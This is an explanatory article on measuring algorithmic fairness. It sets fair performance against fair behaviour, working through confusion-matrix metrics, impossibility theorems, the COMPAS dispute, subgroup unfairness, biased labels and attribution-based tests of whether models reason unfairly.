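# Fair performance and fair behaviour: can a model have one without the other, and how should models be chosen on accuracy and fairness?

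## What do fair performance and fair behaviour mean?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated predictions and decisions treat groups of people equitably. The groups usually differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, ethnicity or age that should not put anyone at a disadvantage. Most of these predictions and decisions come from machine-learning models, which derive a rule from past examples and apply it to new cases. Lenders, employers and courts already act on their output. Research grew quickly after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica and the maker of COMPAS, a tool for estimating whether a defendant will reoffend, argued in public over whether the tool was biased against Black defendants. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) recount in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that the two sides used different measures, and that COMPAS failed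 one and passed the other.

A hiring model, for example, decides which applicants get an interview. Its makers compare its decisions with how people later did in the job, and find it right 80% of the time for both men and women. This is a real kind of equality, and many researchers would call the model fair because of it. But equal accuracy doesn't show what kinds of mistakes the model made for each group. It may have accepted weak men and rejected strong women. It could also count a career break against women but not men, or give a different answer if the same CV carried a different name.

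### Counting right and wrong answers

In this invented example, 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 in each group would do well in it. Each applicant falls into one of four boxes, depending on whether the screen passes them ($D=1$) and whether they would do well ($Y=1$). The counts in the boxes form the confusion matrix, and all the usual rates are ratios of these counts or their sums.

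| | Symbols | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (would do well, passes) | TP | 45 | 35 |
| False positives (would do badly, passes) | FP | 15 | 5 |
| False negatives (would do well, rejected) | FN | 5 | 15 |
| True negatives (would do badly, rejected) | TN | 35 | 45 |
| Accuracy: share of all answers that are right | $P(D=Y)$ | 80% | 80% |
| Base rate: share who truly would do well | $P(Y=1)$ | 50% | 50% |
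| Selection rate: share who pass | $P(D=1)$ | 60% | 40% |
| True positive rate: share of good candidates who pass | $P(D=1 \mid Y=1)$ | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate: share of weak candidates who pass | $P(D=1 \mid Y=0)$ | 30% | 10% |
| Precision: share of those passing who would do well | $P(Y=1 \mid D=1)$ | 75% | 87.5% |

The men and women here are equally good, and the screen makes 20 mistakes about each group. It mostly errs by accepting weak men and rejecting strong women. A strong woman has a 30% chance of being rejected, compared with 10% for a strong man.

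All of this assumes that $Y$ is known and correct, but in practice $Y$ is often the least reliable number in the table. An employer learns how people perform only if it hires them, and a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If managers rate women's work too low, the screen can match those ratings perfectly and still be wrong about how well the women perform. Mitchell and colleagues discuss the same problem with arrests, which courts' tools use as a proxy for crime. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that group will look more criminal in the data than it is.

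### Four kinds of equality, and a gap

Performance parity asks for equal predictive performance in every group. If accuracy is the score, then for any two groups $a$ and $b$

$$P(D=Y \mid A=a) = P(D=Y \mid A=b),$$

where $A$ is the protected attribute. The screen satisfies this exactly. It would not satisfy it under every score, though. F1, a common alternative, is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, and it comes to about 82% for the men and 78% for the women. So even "equal performance" depends on a choice of what to count. Mitchell and colleagues point out what accuracy in particular assumes, which is that a false positive and a false negative cost the same. For a strong applicant that is plainly untrue, since only one of those two mistakes can happen to her.

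Equalised odds looks at the two kinds of mistake separately. It requires

$$P(D=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(D=1 \mid Y=y, A=b) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1,$$

so that both the true positive rate and the false positive rate match. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), which introduced the criterion, lets decisions differ between groups as far as the true outcomes differ and no further. A perfectly accurate model always meets it. The hiring screen misses it by 20 percentage points on both rates.

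Demographic parity drops the truth altogether and compares selection rates:

$$P(D=1 \mid A=a) = P(D=1 \mid A=b).$$

The screen also misses demographic parity by 20 points, passing 60% of one group and 40% of the other. Unlike equalised odds, demographic parity can rule out a perfect model, because a model that passes exactly the right people will pass unequal shares of the two groups whenever their base rates differ.

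Calibration concerns models that give a score $S$ between 0 and 1 before anyone turns it into a yes or no. A score should mean what it appears to mean, for everyone:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=a) = s \quad \text{for every score } s \text{ and group } a.$$

Calibration means that if the screen scores 50 women at 0.7, about 35 of them should turn out well, and the same goes for men. When the screen gives only a yes or no, the nearest equivalent is that the share of those who pass who would do well (the precision) is the same for women and men, and so is the share of those rejected who would do badly. Here 87.5% of the women who pass would do well, compared with 75% of the men, which makes it look very much as if women had to meet a higher standard. When base rates differ between groups, no model can meet equalised odds, demographic parity and calibration at once.

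Exact equality almost never happens, so researchers report how far off a model is. The simplest number is the min-max gap, the score of the best-served group minus the score of the worst-served one:

$$\text{gap}(M) = \max_{a} M_a - \min_{a} M_a,$$

where $M_a$ is any of the rates above for group $a$. For the screen the gap is 0 in accuracy, 4 points in F1 and 20 points in selection rate. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, list nine different ways in which researchers have boiled group scores down to one number, among them the average distance from the mean, the ratio of worst to best, and the worst group's score with no comparison at all. The choice matters because a gap carries no information about level. A model that is right 60% of the time for everybody has a smaller gap than one at 85% and 80%, and hardly anyone would prefer it. This is why Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis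 (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, report each group's score next to the gap, and look for models that raise the lower score while narrowing the difference.

### What a model does beyond its score

"Behaviour" is a looser word than "performance", and the research literature attaches it to at least four different things.

In the plainest sense, a model's behaviour is the decisions it makes: whom it selects, whom it flags, who gets the loan. The hiring screen's 60% and 40% describe behaviour in this sense. Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons for looking at such figures on their own. The people affected may all want the same decision whatever their merits (nobody wants to be detained before trial), and the true outcomes may be missing or badly measured, so that error rates can't be reliably calculated. Equalised odds falls between performance and behaviour,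 because it needs the true outcomes, as any performance measure does, but also describes who bears which kind of mistake.

Fairness also concerns the reasons a model relies on. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. The model approves both, but it counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favour of the other. Comparing outcomes would show no difference between them, unless their debts were slightly larger and the model approved only one.

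A model can also hold associations. Language models store words as lists of numbers, or vectors, whose positions reflect how people use the words. Early tests took the vector for a job such as "doctor" and checked whether it lay closer to "man" or to "woman":

$$\cos(\mathbf{v}_{\text{man}}, \mathbf{v}_{\text{doctor}}) - \cos(\mathbf{v}_{\text{woman}}, \mathbf{v}_{\text{doctor}}),$$

where the cosine is larger the more nearly two vectors point the same way. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, use "association bias" for systematic differences of this kind. They also raise the awkward question of what the right value would be. A model might tie "man" to "soccer" more tightly than its training text does, and one could compare it with that text, or with an ideal in which the word is equally far from both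 sexes. These are different standards and a model can be close to one and far from the other.

Finally, a group-swap test measures how a model reacts when only the person's group changes. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran one on fourteen large language models, the kind that power chatbots. They wrote 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles, identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one, and asked each model whether to offer each candidate a phone interview. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in about 94% of pairs. It said yes only to the candidate with the White name in 953 pairs and only to the one with the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. The thirteen newer models, the latest from April 2026, showed either no significant gap or one in favour of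 Black names, of up to 3.01 points. These fictitious applications had no right answer, so nobody could have computed an accuracy figure from them to use in place of the group-swap results.

One swap test is not enough to show how a model behaves, either. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) took 2,484 résumés and wrote twelve versions of each, with the same work history, education and skills but different names, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive phrases. Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, then estimated a salary, recommended jobs and wrote a short rationale. The average salary was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male version, with every model and in both of the recruiter roles they were assigned. With the descriptive wording held constant, the name, honorific and pronouns accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of this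 gap, in the cases where they had a detectable effect. The rationales described women with more words for warmth and fewer for agency, though much of that came from the design, since the female versions contained words like "empathetic" and the male ones words like "decisive". The job lists showed only a small tilt towards management for men, so a test of those lists alone would have made the models look close to even-handed.

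### Why performance became the working definition

Researchers in language technology have mostly settled on performance parity as their definition of fairness. Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) reason in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* that fairness is about how a society shares out resources, and that the main resource language technology has to share is a system that works. They trace the definition to the philosopher John Rawls. Under it, performance should be equal for all groups, except where equality would leave the least advantaged worse off. The min-max gap suits this definition because it takes the worst-served group into account. Brandl and colleagues call the approach "capability-centered".

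There is also a practical reason. Cabello and colleagues observe that most language applications perform the same service repeatedly, with results that can be checked against an answer key. Anyone who already has a test set with known answers only needs to label it by group and compute the usual score for each group.

The argument is strongest for applications like speech recognition, where the speaker is the one who benefits. Every error is a nuisance to them, so equal accuracy comes close to equal benefit. The argument is much weaker for the hiring screen, because its user is the employer, and an applicant benefits from getting the interview rather than from the system's accuracy itself. Cabello and colleagues define the groups as end users, so the relevant comparison is between text *by* women and text *by* men. Under that definition, a model could serve women well as writers and still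 produce stereotypes about them. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues had a related worry about the definition they adopted, and asked whether a model with equal performance might still rely on evidence that some groups find convincing and others do not.

### Fair outcomes and fair process

That worry belongs to an older distinction between the fairness of a result and the fairness of the way someone reached it. Psychologists and philosophers call these distributive and procedural fairness, and have found that people accept a bad result more readily when they think the process was fair. Performance parity, equalised odds, demographic parity and calibration all concern results. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, offer a definition for the process: similar people from different groups should meet with similar decision logic. If $\Phi(x)$ stands for the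 logic that a model applies to person $x$, then

$$d_\Phi\big(\Phi(x_i), \Phi(x_j)\big) \approx 0 \quad \text{whenever } d_x(x_i, x_j) \approx 0,$$

with $x_i$ from one group and $x_j$ from the other, and $d_\Phi$ and $d_x$ measuring how different two pieces of logic, or two people, are. The hard part is getting hold of $\Phi$, for which they use scores of how much each input feature contributed to the prediction.

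An earlier definition, from Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in 2018, relied instead on the share of people who consider it fair to use every one of the model's input features. Wang and colleagues object that a model may have access to race without using it unfairly. Their example is a small neural network trained on the COMPAS data. Its gap in demographic parity was 0.24, well over the 0.10 that they allow, yet they found no significant difference in its logic between African-American defendants and others. (They compared only 100 matched pairs, so they could have missed a modest difference.) On Adult, a standard data set of census records, they found a model whose logic clearly differed between men and women but whose equalised-odds gap was 0.089, just inside the limit, although it failed demographic parity. So the two kinds of fairness often go together, but neither guarantees the other.

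*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) reports an objection by Xiang and Raji that machine-learning researchers have narrowed the meaning of the legal term "procedural justice". In law, it covers the whole system around a decision, including the rules that bind the decision-maker. On that reading, a rejected applicant's chance to contest the result would matter at least as much as the model's feature weights.

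Someone choosing between candidate models has two criteria, predictive performance and fairness, and fairness divides into fair performance and fair behaviour. Fair performance can usually be measured on the same test set as accuracy. Most aspects of fair behaviour need separate tests, such as swapping names, computing attribution scores or probing word associations, so a team has to decide to run them. *Fairness and Explainability* (2022) suggests one occasion for doing so, when two models score equally on both accuracy and the standard fairness measures and differ only in how they reach their answers.

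## Can equal accuracy hide unequal errors and decisions?

The hiring screen was right about 80% of the men and 80% of the women, but it passed 60 men and only 40 women. Equal accuracy can hide a larger gap. For example, two groups might each have 100 applicants, 50 of them good. In group A the model makes 20 false positives and no false negatives, so it passes all 50 good candidates and 20 weak ones. In group B it makes 20 false negatives and no false positives, so it passes 30 good candidates and no weak ones. Accuracy is 80% in both groups, but the model passes 70 people in A and 30 in B, and it rejects 40% of the good candidates in B and none in A.

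The people a model selects are everyone who truly has the outcome, minus those it misses, plus those it lets in by mistake. For a group of $n$ people with base rate $p$, this gives

$$\text{selection rate} = p + \frac{FP - FN}{n}.$$

Accuracy depends only on the sum $FP + FN$, while the selection rate, for a given base rate $p$, depends on the difference $FP - FN$. If the model is wrong about a share $e$ of each group, the selection rate can be anywhere from $p - e$ to $p + e$, as long as $p$ is between $e$ and $1 - e$. Two groups with the same base rate and the same accuracy can therefore differ by up to $2e$ in selection rate. That is 40 percentage points at 80% accuracy, as in the example, and 10 at 95%. Very high accuracy therefore limits this kind of unfairness, but models that predict people's behaviour are rarely that accurate. COMPAS, the courtroom tool, was right about two defendants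 in three.

Checking the two kinds of error separately would reveal the problem. Equalised odds is designed to do this, and it works well here because the two groups have the same base rate.

### When base rates differ

Now suppose the model meets equalised odds, with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, but 60% of group A and 20% of group B actually have the outcome.

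| Per 100 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly have the outcome | 60 | 20 |
| True positives | 48 | 16 |
| False negatives | 12 | 4 |
| False positives | 8 | 16 |
| True negatives | 32 | 64 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Selection rate | 56% | 32% |
| Precision | 86% | 50% |

Accuracy and both error rates are equal across the groups, but one in seven positive predictions is wrong in group A, compared with half in group B. Which group is worse off depends on what selection means. If it means a job interview, group B does rather well, since 32 of its members get one and only 20 merit it. If it means detention before trial, 16 harmless people in group B are detained, compared with 8 in group A.

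The difference in precision follows from the base rates. The true positives in a group make up a share $p \times \text{TPR}$ of it and the false positives a share $(1-p) \times \text{FPR}$, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that a selected person truly has the outcome:

$$\frac{\text{PPV}}{1-\text{PPV}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}},$$

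with PPV ("positive predictive value") standing for precision. The last factor is 4 in both groups. The one before it is 1.5 in A and 0.25 in B, so the odds come to 6 to 1 in A and 1 to 1 in B. As long as the error rates stay equal, the base rates will keep the precisions apart. (The one useful exception is a model that never makes a false positive, which has a precision of 100% everywhere.) To bring B's precision up to A's without missing more true cases, the model would need a false positive rate of 3.3% in B. A person in A without the outcome would then be six times as likely to be wrongly selected as the same sort of person in B.

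Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, rearranged this relation into the form that researchers now usually cite, with FNR for the false negative rate:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR}).$$

If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, they can't also share both error rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that give a score rather than a yes or no. They asked for calibration in each group, and for two kinds of balance: people who truly have the outcome should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't. All of this is possible only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. A few lines of algebra show why. Call the average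 score of the true cases $y$ and that of the others $x$. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so $py + (1-p)x = p$, and hence

$$x = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-y).$$

If the true cases average 0.8 in both groups of the last example, the others must average 0.30 in A and 0.05 in B. Two different base rates can give the same $x$ only when $y = 1$ and $x = 0$, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that all three conditions can nearly hold only when one of the two special cases nearly holds. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, including when they are a human judge's estimates.

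The pattern appears even where there is no reason to suspect prejudice. In *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) took more than 500,000 real bank account applications and gave each an invented group label, so that fraud was four times as common in one group as in the other. They trained various learning algorithms on the data. The algorithms differed in accuracy and fairness, but all of them produced more false positives and fewer false negatives for the group with more fraud.

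### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica and the maker of COMPAS, then called Northpointe, were arguing about exactly this conflict, though neither side put it that way at first. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who faced a new criminal charge within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated 5 and above as "higher risk". The counts that it published give these figures:

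| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica compared the tool's error rates by race. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labelled higher risk, and white defendants who did reoffend were far more likely than their Black counterparts to be labelled low risk. On this view, a tool is fair if people who will not reoffend have the same chance of being wrongly labelled higher risk, whatever their race.

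In Northpointe's view, a fair tool gives a judge a score that means the same thing for everyone. It argued that Black and white defendants with higher-risk scores were about equally likely to reoffend (the 63% and 59% in the last row), and that COMPAS ranked defendants of both races by risk about equally well. The company, now named Equivant, complains in its *Response to ProPublica* that the reporters chose statistics that ignored the different base rates. People often describe its defence as "equal accuracy", and ProPublica's summary says the tool predicted correctly 59% and 63% of the time, but those figures are precision. Accuracy in the ordinary sense was 67% and 64%.

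Chouldechova's identity shows how much of the gap the base rates explain. If COMPAS had had the same precision and false negative rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 27%, compared with 45% for Black defendants. Most of the gap was therefore unavoidable for a tool that kept precision and the false negative rate equal. Northpointe could have chosen to keep something else equal. ProPublica's follow-up article, *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, describes how Chouldechova reinterpreted the scores so that they were wrong equally often about both races. Precision stayed at 59% for white defendants but rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants, so the label no longer meant the same for both groups.

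In *Towards Supporting and Documenting Algorithmic Fairness in the Data Science Workflow*, Harrison, Hanson and Ur describe the COMPAS case as a choice between models. Northpointe presumably had several candidates, and may have compared one with equal accuracy to one with equal false positive rates. Nobody outside the company knows which models it considered or why it chose the one it did.

According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica's data set includes too many reoffenders, which raises the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This inflates the base rates and precision in the table but barely changes the error rates or accuracy, so ProPublica's central finding still holds.

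### One rule, different error rates

The impossibility results leave both sides with a defensible idea of fairness. But Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that a gap in error rates is poor evidence of discrimination.

Suppose a judge knows every defendant's exact risk of reoffending and detains everyone at 50% or above. Group A has 50 defendants with a 60% risk and 50 with a 20% risk. Group B has 20 defendants with a 60% risk and 80 with a 20% risk. The judge treats people of equal risk the same way. But of the people who would not have reoffended, the judge detains 20 out of 60 in A and 8 out of 72 in B, so the false positive rates are 33% and 11%. The rate is higher in group A because more of its members are above the threshold, and some people above any threshold would not have reoffended.

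Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Discrimination depends on where the threshold is set for each group, so a test for it should look at people near the threshold, at the margin. A false positive rate also averages over people far from the threshold, so it reflects the whole spread of risk in the group. In the Broward County data, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were arrested again for a violent offence. Corbett-Davies and Goel built their own model of that risk, which was slightly better at telling reoffenders from non-reoffenders among Black defendants than among white ones. (The chance that it ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white ones.) The false positive rate was still much higher for Black defendants.

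They then made the model worse on purpose, by blurring together the scores of low-risk and high-risk Black defendants. With the cut-off fixed at 25%, the false positive rates became equal once the ranking of Black defendants was barely better than chance, at 0.57. A tool can therefore have equal error rates even when it barely separates high-risk from low-risk defendants in one group. The false positive rate can also fall for reasons unrelated to the tool. If the police began arresting many more Black people for minor drug offences, and courts released them as low risk, the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall because the calculation would include more harmless people.

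This is a strong argument against reading an error-rate gap as proof of bias, but it doesn't make the gap meaningless. Real tools can only estimate a person's risk from the facts their makers collected, and if those facts are poorer for one group, the estimates for that group will bunch around the average. A gap may come from that, from a lower cut-off for one group, or from a true difference in risk, and someone has to find out which. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, in a 2023 expanded version of the paper, mention a failed 2019 Idaho bill that would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates, whatever the cause of any gap.

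Northpointe's standard also has a loophole. Suppose a bank wants to turn away Black applicants, and Black and white applicants from the same postcode default equally often. If the bank scored everyone by postcode alone, ignoring income and credit history, its scores would be calibrated for both races, but it could still refuse nearly all the creditworthy Black applicants in poorer areas. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood.

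### Subgroups that the averages hide

These comparisons also depend on which groups someone thought to compare. Black and white defendants with the same COMPAS score reoffended at roughly the same rate, but men and women with the same score did not. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so a judge who treated equal scores as equal risk would have been too harsh on women.

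Unfairness to people with a particular combination of attributes is harder to detect. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population split evenly by race and sex, and a classifier that selects only Black men and white women, and all of them. It selects half of the men, half of the women, half of the Black people and half of the white people, so it passes separate checks by race and by sex even though Black women have no chance of being selected. If the true outcome is a coin toss unrelated to race or sex, the error rates match on both checks as well. Accuracy is then 50% in each of the four subgroups, because selecting everyone and selecting no one are right equally often, so even a team that broke accuracy down by race and sex together would see nothing wrong.

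This problem arose in law long before it arose in computer science. Mitchell and colleagues cite the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's analysis of lawsuits that Black women brought against employers and lost. The women could not show sex discrimination because white women had not suffered it, or race discrimination because Black men had not.

One remedy is to check more subgroups, but their number doubles with each yes-or-no attribute. No model that makes errors can treat every possible set of people equally, because one such set is the people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore choose a family of subgroups in advance and search for the one treated worst, multiplying each subgroup's gap by its share of the population. This weighting keeps chance results in tiny groups from dominating, but it also allows a large gap for a small group. They proved that, under standard assumptions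 about computational difficulty, no method can find the worst subgroup quickly in every case, though ordinary learning methods do so reasonably well in practice. On a data set about crime in American communities, they trained a classifier that made useful predictions while keeping false positive rates roughly equal across every group that a weighted sum of 18 protected attributes could define. Without such a search, unequal treatment of subgroups seems to be common. Popoola and Sheppard cite a 2019 follow-up by the same team in which standard fairness methods often achieved equality for each attribute but left large gaps for combinations of attributes.

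### When the label measures the wrong thing

Every figure so far treats the recorded outcome as the truth. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined the best-known case in which it wasn't, a commercial algorithm for choosing which patients should get extra help with complex health needs. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the study used data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital, and industry estimates suggest that tools of this kind cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But less is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were.

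The algorithm was good at predicting cost, the task its makers had set. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes that its predictions were equally good for Black and white patients, so comparing accuracy by race would have found nothing. Comparing selection rates would have been misleading. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those the algorithm picked for extra help, which looks generous. With the faulty proxy corrected, their share would have been 46.5%, a figure that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also reports. The researchers found the bias only because they had a separate measure of how ill people were.

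*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that Obermeyer and colleagues limited their conclusions to one algorithm at one medical centre and later developed a corrected version that was both fairer and more accurate. Courts are less able to make such a correction because arrests and convictions are usually the only data available. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe policing distorts less than arrests for minor offences.

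### When is unequal selection fair?

A natural objection to many of these examples is that unequal selection isn't unjust when the groups really differ. On this view, if 60% of one group and 20% of another would repay a loan, a bank that lends to more of the first group is only being accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel defend this position. They accept that past discrimination contributes to differences in reoffending, but they think it is misleading to call an algorithm unfair for measuring those differences correctly. They would treat people of similar risk alike.

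A small survey suggests that many people share part of this intuition. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people to rate imaginary cancer-detection systems for two racial groups. When participants saw no difference between the groups in how well separately trained models worked, they preferred a system with equal accuracy. When they saw a difference, they often rated a system that preserved it as fairer. The survey asked about accuracy, not about who gets selected. Tong and colleagues recruited through a university department, graduate residences and data-science groups, so the result may not hold for the public. They also report both that unequal training data made people more willing to accept the difference and that it made them less willing, which is hard to reconcile.

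The reply works only if the difference is real, which a confusion matrix can't establish. In the hospital case, the apparent difference in need was false, so the reply fails. In Broward County, the 51% and 39% reflect both offending and policing, and these data alone can't separate the two. An independent measure of the outcome would help most, such as clinical tests instead of bills, or surveys of crime victims instead of arrests. How people got into the data also matters. The police decide who becomes a defendant, as Mitchell and colleagues note, so the base rate among people arrested may be a poor guide to the rate in the groups they came from.

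If the difference holds up, the next step is to check whether people near the cut-off have the same true risk in both groups, and whether the model ignored facts that would have distinguished between individuals, as the postcode lender did. Even a correctly measured difference may be a bad basis for the decision. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish data that misdescribe the world from data that accurately describe an unjust world, and more careful measurement fixes only the first problem. Much then depends on what else the decision-maker could do. If members of one group miss more court dates because they lack transport or childcare, a court could pay for those or send text-message reminders, so the higher rate would be a poor reason to detain more of them.

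## Can an equally accurate model reason unfairly?

A bank's model could be right about 85% of men and 85% of women, make the same mix of mistakes about both, and lend to both at the same rate. It would pass every check described so far, but it could still count part-time work against women and not men, while another feature, such as years at the same address, made up the difference. A woman who works part-time would then be refused a loan that a man with the same record would get, and an extra loan to another woman would do little to help her. If part-time work became more common, a gap in lending could also open up even though the model hadn't changed.

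Checking whether a model reasons unfairly requires finding out what it relies on. This is hard because a neural network's answer comes from thousands or billions of small calculations, too many for a person to follow. Researchers mostly use feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to the answer. Most of the evidence on unfair reasoning therefore depends on the accuracy of those scores.

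### Whose evidence does a language model use?

Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues first recruited people through a website for paid study participants. Each person read about ten short texts, chose an answer for each, and marked the words that had led them to it, which are called their rationale. Some texts were customer reviews (from a dataset called DynaSent) or film reviews (SST-2), to be labelled positive or negative. The rest were common-sense questions with five possible answers (CoS-E). The analysis covers 744 people in six equal groups: Black, Latino and White people, each split into those under 36 and those over 37. The researchers replaced many recruits whose stated ethnicity did not match their profile, particularly people registered as Latino who described themselves as White, so ethnicity is more clear-cut in these groups than in the populations they represent.

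The researchers then trained 16 language models on the same three tasks. The models are related to BERT, which Google released in 2018, and are far smaller than today's chatbots. The researchers used two attribution methods to extract the models' rationales. Attention rollout adds up how much weight the network's attention layers place on each word. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the answer and traces the credit for it back through the network to the words. Both methods give every word a score, and the researchers kept only the highest-scoring words, as many as the group under comparison typically marked. They compared rationales only on the 522 texts for which all six groups had chosen the same answer, so that differences in answers could not explain differences in rationales.

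Their main measure of agreement is token-level F1, which applies the F1 score from the hiring example to words. Take the review "The food was cold and the waiter was rude", and suppose the model's top three words are "food", "cold" and "rude". One reader marks "cold" and "rude". Two of the model's three words are among hers, so precision $P$ is 2/3. The model found both of her words, so recall $R$ (another name for the true positive rate) is 1. Then

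$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1}{\tfrac{2}{3} + 1} = 0.8.$$

Another reader marks "the waiter was rude". Only "rude" overlaps, which gives a precision of 1/3, a recall of 1/4 and an F1 of 0.29. Both readers and the model label the review negative, but the model's evidence is much closer to the first reader's.

On both sets of reviews, the models' words matched those of older annotators better than those of younger ones in all three ethnic groups, except that on film reviews the models were closer to young White annotators than to older White annotators. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues conclude that the models matched older or White annotators best. The average F1 was 0.29, and the gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054. On the common-sense questions, the match differed little between groups.

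A model's agreement with a group's answers did not predict its agreement with the group's reasons, although the researchers give no coefficient for this. Larger models gave better answers, but in most comparisons their rationales looked less like people's, and the gaps between groups were no smaller.

Part of the age pattern may arise because older annotators marked more words. If a person and a model each marked 30% of the words at random, about 30% of the words each marked would also be marked by the other, so the F1 would be about 0.3. On customer reviews, older White annotators marked 34.7% of the words and younger ones 29.1%. The researchers let the model mark as many words as the group did, so chance alone would produce an F1 gap of roughly 0.056.

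The exception fits too, because on film reviews the young White annotators marked more than the older ones (32.7% against 29.1%). On the common-sense questions, where all six groups marked between 31.9% and 34.1%, the differences nearly disappeared. Even the average score of 0.29 is about what random marking would achieve. There may still be a real difference, but anyone repeating the study should first subtract the score each group would get by chance.

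Even a genuine match with human reasons would not show how a model works. The researchers measured plausibility, which is how reasonable a rationale looks to people. They distinguish this from faithfulness, which is whether the marked words produced the model's answer. Testing faithfulness requires deleting or changing those words and seeing whether the prediction changes. Earlier work found that the two attribution methods often give unrelated rationales for the same model, so at least one must often be wrong about what the model is doing.

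Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues also predict that models will be less robust for the groups whose reasons they share least. This is sensible, since a model that relies on cues only some people treat as evidence may fail when the texts change. But they did not test the prediction, and their groups were readers who all saw the same texts, so no group was served worse by a model. A direct test would check where accuracy falls on texts written by members of each group, preferably from a source the models had not seen.

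The study's firmest finding is that readers who agree on an answer often disagree about the evidence for it. On the reviews, young Black annotators' rationales differed the most from everyone else's. A model's score against a single set of human rationales therefore depends partly on whose rationales they are.

### Do similar people meet the same logic?

Wang and colleagues test their definition of a fair process by comparing a model's attributions for similar people from different groups, which requires no human rationales.

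They start by pairing people from different groups. If the groups are men and women, they pick 50 women at random from the test data and find the most similar man for each, then pick 50 men and find the most similar woman for each. They measure similarity by the straight-line distance between two people's records, after rescaling the features so that no single one dominates.

They then compute attributions for all 200 people with SHAP, a method based on the theory of how to divide a team's winnings among its players. Suppose a loan model gives the average applicant a 40% chance of approval. Given only one applicant's income, the model puts her chance at 60%. Given only her debt, it puts it at 30%, and given both, 54%. Income adds 20 points when it comes first and 24 when it comes after debt, so its attribution is the average, 22. Debt subtracts 10 points when it comes first and 6 when it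 comes after income, so its attribution is −8. The two attributions add up to 14, the difference between her 54% chance and the average applicant's 40%.

Each person now has a list of scores, one for each feature, and each group has 100 such lists. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart the two sets are:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k}(E_1, E_1) + \overline{k}(E_2, E_2) - 2\,\overline{k}(E_1, E_2).$$

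Here $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the two sets, and the bar means the average over all pairings. The similarity $k$ is close to 1 for nearly identical lists and close to 0 for very different ones. The result is well above zero if women's lists resemble each other more than they resemble men's, and men's lists resemble each other more than they resemble women's.

The last step is a permutation test, because a distance is hard to interpret without a comparison. The researchers repeatedly shuffle the 200 lists into two random sets of 100. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the random sets are at least as far apart as the real ones. If it is 0.05 or less, they call the process unfair.

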